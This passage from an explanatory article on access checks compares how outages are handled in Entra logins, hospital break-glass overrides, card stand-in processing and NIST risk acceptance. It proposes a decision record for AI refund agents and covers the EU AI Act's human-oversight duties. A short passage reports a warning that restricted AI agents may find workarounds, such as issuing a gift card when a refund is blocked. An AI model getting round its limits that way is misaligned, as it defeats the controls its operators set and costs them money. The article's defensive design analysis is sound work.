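Oathpost's default contradicts its own documentation, which, as Shaw notes, recommends failing closed for every role in "enforce" mode. An administrator who sees "enforce" in a policy could easily assume that no call runs without approval. One useful safeguard is that a role can be stricter than its organisation's default but never looser. If a company sets the default to fail closed, no team can later set its own role to fail open.

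A vendor can't know how much harm a wrong action would do to each customer, and it usually doesn't suffer that harm itself. But it does get complaints when its product stops people from working, so it has a reason to ship a permissive setting. A company can protect itself by explicitly setting the behaviour it wants in every product, even where it matches the default, so that an upgrade can't change it.

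### What Entra grants and refuses in an outage

When its main service fails, Entra by default lets in only requests that match a recent successful login. Abdo, a Microsoft vice president, explained in 2021 that a backup service saves a snapshot of each successful login for up to three days. Each snapshot covers one combination of user, device, application and resource. If the main service doesn't answer a request, a gateway passes it to the backup, which looks for an exact match among its snapshots. The backup runs on separate systems and network paths, and Virtualization Review reports that it also handles a small share of logins in normal times, to confirm that it works.

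The backup can't start new sessions, so someone who hasn't used an application on the same device in the last three days has to wait. Most requests only renew existing sessions, a share that Abdo put at 93%. Microsoft's *resilience defaults* documentation (the June 2026 version) describes how the backup handles each case:

| Request during an outage | Result |
|---|---|
| New session, or any login by a guest user | Refused |
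| Existing session with no access policy | Granted |
| Existing session that has already met the policy's requirements | Granted |
| Existing session that has not met them | Depends on whether the policy applies to this user |

The defaults matter in the last case. Suppose a policy requires administrators to confirm their login with a second method, such as a code on a phone, before they open Microsoft's management website. A user who isn't an administrator opens the site without a code, and then an outage begins. When the session is due for renewal, the backup must check again whether the policy applies, but it can't look up the user's current role. If resilience defaults are on, it relies on the role recorded at the start of the session and renews access without asking for a code; otherwise, it blocks the user.

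The backup has the same difficulty with group membership, the user's country, the strength of the login method, and Microsoft's estimates of how risky a login or user is. If someone became an administrator after the session began, the backup would treat that person as an ordinary user and skip the second check. It also accepts an earlier login by a weaker method, even for a resource that normally requires a phishing-resistant one. Abdo lists the user, application, device platform and network address among the things the backup can still check live.

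The backup still refuses a user whose account an administrator has disabled or deleted, whose access someone has explicitly revoked, or whose account Microsoft has flagged as high-risk, even if this happened just before the outage. That user can't return until the main service recovers. However, the backup can't run a new check for whether a login certificate has been revoked, so Microsoft advises administrators to revoke the session itself. Entra thus accepts outdated information about roles and groups but not about suspended accounts, much as the retailer sends suspensions ahead of other policy changes.

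Switching the defaults off can block far more people than an administrator intends. The backup can't determine who belongs to a group, so a policy meant for a group of 20 people blocks everyone in the organisation from the applications it covers. Microsoft recommends naming the individuals in such a policy instead.

Customers can't easily find out in advance how a particular policy will behave. According to Microsoft's page on resilience defaults, the backup extends a session even if a policy requires a new login every hour, but the May 2026 version of its page on the backup system lists that kind of policy among those that don't support the backup. Microsoft doesn't offer customers a trial run. It runs its own tests every month, but not for every customer. After the backup has been used, an administrator can search the login records for sessions it renewed.

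The backup treats software differently from people. It protects programs that use a "managed identity", which Azure creates and maintains, but not those registered as "service principals", another common kind of account for software. If the retailer had registered its refund agents as service principals, they might lose access during an outage while staff kept working.

Microsoft turned the defaults on for existing policies as well as new ones, so many administrators have probably never made this choice. It recommends leaving them on and writes that "there aren't direct security concerns". That is probably reasonable for most companies, since the backup renews access only for people who logged in recently. But someone removed from a sensitive group just before an outage could keep their access during it, so a company may want to turn the defaults off for the few applications where that matters.

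### Break-glass access in hospitals

A doctor treating an unconscious patient may need a record that the hospital's rules don't let her open. Many hospitals therefore offer break-glass access, which overrides a refusal in an emergency and is logged and reviewed afterwards. In her doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Lillian Røstad argues that care is too unpredictable for strict rules and that in a crisis, access to information matters more than privacy.

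The usual safeguards make the override slightly inconvenient, as Hystad (2014) explains in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records. Staff give a reason and enter their password again, they may have to repeat the override for each part of the record, and the access expires. Under Norway's code for information security in health care, hospitals should follow up every emergency override as a deviation from normal practice. Patients Know Best, a company that provides online health records, emails registered patients when someone uses emergency access to their record and sends the organisation's privacy officer a report. The email is a sensible addition because it informs the person whom misuse would harm.

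These safeguards depend on overrides being rare. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a hospital record system and found that staff used its exception mechanisms too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was so large, and the recorded reasons so uninformative, that nobody could realistically audit it for misuse. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which about 45% of users had authorised their own access to patient records, affecting about half of the 100,000 records.

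Most of these overrides may not have been emergencies. Norwegian systems have one override for emergencies and another for ordinary work that the rules don't cover, such as when a patient moves to a different ward. According to Hystad, Røstad later counted 54,096 uses of the ordinary override in a single month at eight hospitals. Spending one minute reviewing each use would take about 900 hours, or a month of full-time work for six people. At Rikshospitalet in Oslo, the same override accounted for about 15% of all documents that staff opened, and a third of its heaviest users didn't consciously choose among the listed reasons.

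Some staff do snoop, but frequent overrides don't prove it. Hystad cites a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers in which 17.6% admitted reading a record at least once without a good professional reason, and 26.5% said missing permissions had kept them from doing their work. The rules apparently allowed some improper access while also blocking legitimate work, and an override that anyone could use fixed only the second problem.

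Hospitals could have used the log to correct the rules. Røstad concluded that access should follow the course of a patient's treatment, so that referring a patient to a specialist, for example, would give that specialist access to the record. The retailer could set a threshold for reviewing its own rules. If managers override the engine more than 20 times a week for the same reason, someone should either write a rule that allows those refunds or find out why managers keep paying them.

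### Card payments when the bank can't answer

If the bank that issued a card is unreachable when a shop requests approval for a purchase, the card network can decide in the bank's place. Visa and Mastercard both offer this service, which they call stand-in processing. The bank sets limits in advance, such as a maximum amount per purchase and a maximum total per card per day. The network approves purchases within these limits, refuses cards that its records show the bank has blocked, and sends the bank a list of its decisions once the connection returns.

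The issuing bank generally bears the loss if the network approves a purchase for a customer who has no money left, so it has a reason to set the limits carefully. Suppose customers make 10,000 purchases averaging $40 during an outage, and the bank would have refused 0.5% of them. If the network approves them all and the bank recovers nothing from the 50 it would have refused, the bank loses about $2,000. Refusing every purchase would block 9,950 that the bank would have approved, and some of those customers might switch to another bank's card.

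If the terminal can't reach the network, some chip cards can approve small purchases by themselves. The chip tracks the number and total value of the payments it has approved since it last contacted the bank. Once either reaches a limit the bank set in advance, the card needs a connection. A shop may also accept a card without any approval and submit the payment later, but then the shop usually loses the money if the bank refuses.

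In each arrangement, whoever goes ahead without the bank's decision normally pays if that choice was wrong. Hospitals can't copy this part of the design because nobody can make a leaked diagnosis private again, whereas a bank can cover a bad payment out of its profits. The card system also works without anyone exercising judgement during the outage, which helps with routine payments but would not help a doctor with a patient whose case no one foresaw.

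### Acceptance by a named official

US federal agencies follow a more formal procedure, the Risk Management Framework published by NIST. Before an agency runs a computer system, a senior official called the authorising official must formally accept the risk of running it. The official receives a plan of the system's protections, an assessment of how well they work, and a list of known weaknesses with a schedule for fixing them. The official can then approve the system, approve it with conditions, or refuse. Staff can prepare all the documents, but only the official can accept the risk. Approval either expires on a set date or lasts as long as the agency keeps monitoring the system.

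This gives the decision to someone senior enough to refuse and leaves a record of who accepted what. But the approval covers a whole system, while checks are often relaxed through small changes between reviews. Under the framework, agencies should assess changes as they happen, which works only if somebody recognises that lengthening a cache's lifetime affects security.

An official can also accept a risk that other people will bear. Under NIST's guidance, officials should consider harm to individuals as well as to the agency, but those individuals don't approve the decision. Naming an owner for a relaxation ensures that someone knows about it, but doesn't make it fair to the customers or patients it puts at risk.

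### A decision record for the refund cache

The retailer could use a shorter version of the same procedure for its refund cache. A complete record might fit on one page:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | From 7 December 2026, reuse the engine's approval of refunds by the refund agents for 15 minutes instead of one. |
| Scope | One enforcement point, in front of the payment system, and refunds of up to $500. The payment system still checks each order for an earlier refund and applies the $400,000 daily cap. |
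| Reason | To keep paying refunds during short engine outages. The expected gain is about 42 refunds a month. |
| Maximum exposure | $12,000 in refunds after a suspension, up from $800 at the normal pace. |
| Owner | Ruth Allen, director of customer operations. Her budget pays for wrong refunds and for calls from customers whose refunds fail. |
| Substitute controls | Each stored approval covers at most $12,000. A suspension goes directly to the enforcement point, which deletes the stored approval and confirms. If no confirmation arrives within a minute, the engineer on duty blocks the agents' access to the payment system. |
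| Expiry | 7 March 2027. The software returns to one minute on that date unless the owner signs again. |
| Trigger for reversal | An unconfirmed suspension, or more than five refunds paid after any suspension. The engineer on duty can restore the one-minute setting without asking anyone. |

Whoever writes down the reason has to calculate the gain, which here comes almost entirely from outages. Suppose the engine fails three times a month for 14 minutes each, roughly the downtime of an engine that works 99.9% of the time. An outage can begin at any point in the life of a stored approval, so a 15-minute approval covers about 7.5 minutes of each outage on average, and a one-minute approval covers about half a minute. The longer setting therefore covers about 21 more minutes of outage a month, enough for about 42 refunds. If each refused refund costs the retailer $5, as in the earlier example,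 the change saves about $2,500 a year.

The average suspension, however, would now let through 14 more refunds, worth $5,600. If all of them were wrong, the longer cache would pay for itself only if suspensions happened less often than about once every two years. But if the direct message to the enforcement point, one of the substitute controls, works nine times out of ten, the average added loss falls to $560 per suspension, and the change is worthwhile with up to four suspensions a year. An owner who saw only the graph of failed refunds would probably have approved the change without asking for the direct message.

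Agents stuck in a loop may pay refunds much faster than usual. The $12,000 cap on each stored approval keeps refunds within the maximum in the record however fast the agents work, as long as the enforcement point counts correctly. The retailer should test the counting and the suspension message before the owner signs.

The expiry date ends the 15-minute setting even if everyone forgets about it. Without one, the setting would stay in place after the engine became more reliable and the change was no longer needed. The reversal can be quick because it only restores a setting the retailer has used before.

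### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets related requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Article 9 requires a risk management process that continues throughout a system's life. The provider must identify foreseeable risks, including those from predictable misuse, take measures against them, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically, so that people can trace dangerous situations and monitor how it works. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, override its output, and stop it.

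None of the three articles sets a maximum revocation lag, requires checks to fail closed, or requires a named person to accept the remaining risk. But under them, a provider that lengthened a cache in a high-risk system would have trouble showing that its risk management was continuous if nobody had assessed the change. A stored approval that lets the system keep acting for another hour would also be hard to reconcile with a stop button, though the Act doesn't address that case directly.

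As of December 2026, none of these duties applies yet. The amendment that postponed them, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, followed delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to oversee it. According to the National Law Review, the amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, last updated in October 2026, gives the exact dates:

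- 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include AI for hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery

An agent that pays refunds for a shop probably isn't high-risk under either heading, so the shop would keep its decision record for its own benefit. A bank whose agents assess credit applications has a stronger reason to start early, because it will need to explain its logs and oversight a year from now.

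### When procedure gets in the way

The obvious objection is that checks take time, and people in a hurry will avoid them. *Reconciling security and care in digital medicine* describes this happening at two small Swedish hospitals, where staff stuck passwords above their computers and left the patient registration system logged in for everyone to use. They worked faster, but the log could no longer show who had opened what.

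A cumbersome override procedure can also lead managers to relax the checks further. At Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway, staff found it cumbersome to use the override so often. According to Hystad, the hospital therefore granted wider permanent access than it had first wanted. Staff using that access no longer had to give a reason or re-enter a password, so some of the exceptions that the override was meant to make visible no longer showed up as exceptions.

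AI agents may find workarounds too. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can lead agents to act in ways nobody anticipated. An agent that can't pay a refund through the usual tool might issue a gift card of the same value, which a rule about refunds wouldn't cover.

Most of the time needed for approval can be spent before an outage. Card issuers agree in advance what the network may approve when their systems fail. The retailer could likewise sign off on a few limits, such as refunds of up to $50 for the first hour of an outage and no more than $5,000 in total. An engineer who stays within those limits needs no further permission, even at three in the morning, and the payment system can enforce them automatically.

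The amount of procedure can also depend on how much harm a relaxation could cause. A team leader could approve one that adds less than $1,000 of possible loss by filling in one line with the amount and an expiry date. Larger changes, and any that risk harm money can't repair, would need the full record. Teams might split a large change into several small ones to stay under the threshold, so the retailer would also need to limit the total possible loss from all open relaxations.

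Limits agreed in advance rest on guesses about future outages, and some of those guesses will be wrong. An owner who signs dozens of records a month may also stop reading them, as people do with permission prompts. The owner would probably read more carefully if there were fewer, larger decisions, each with the maximum loss on the first line. If an outage outlasts the agreed limits, the engineer can phone the owner for a new decision and hold refunds in a queue until the owner answers.
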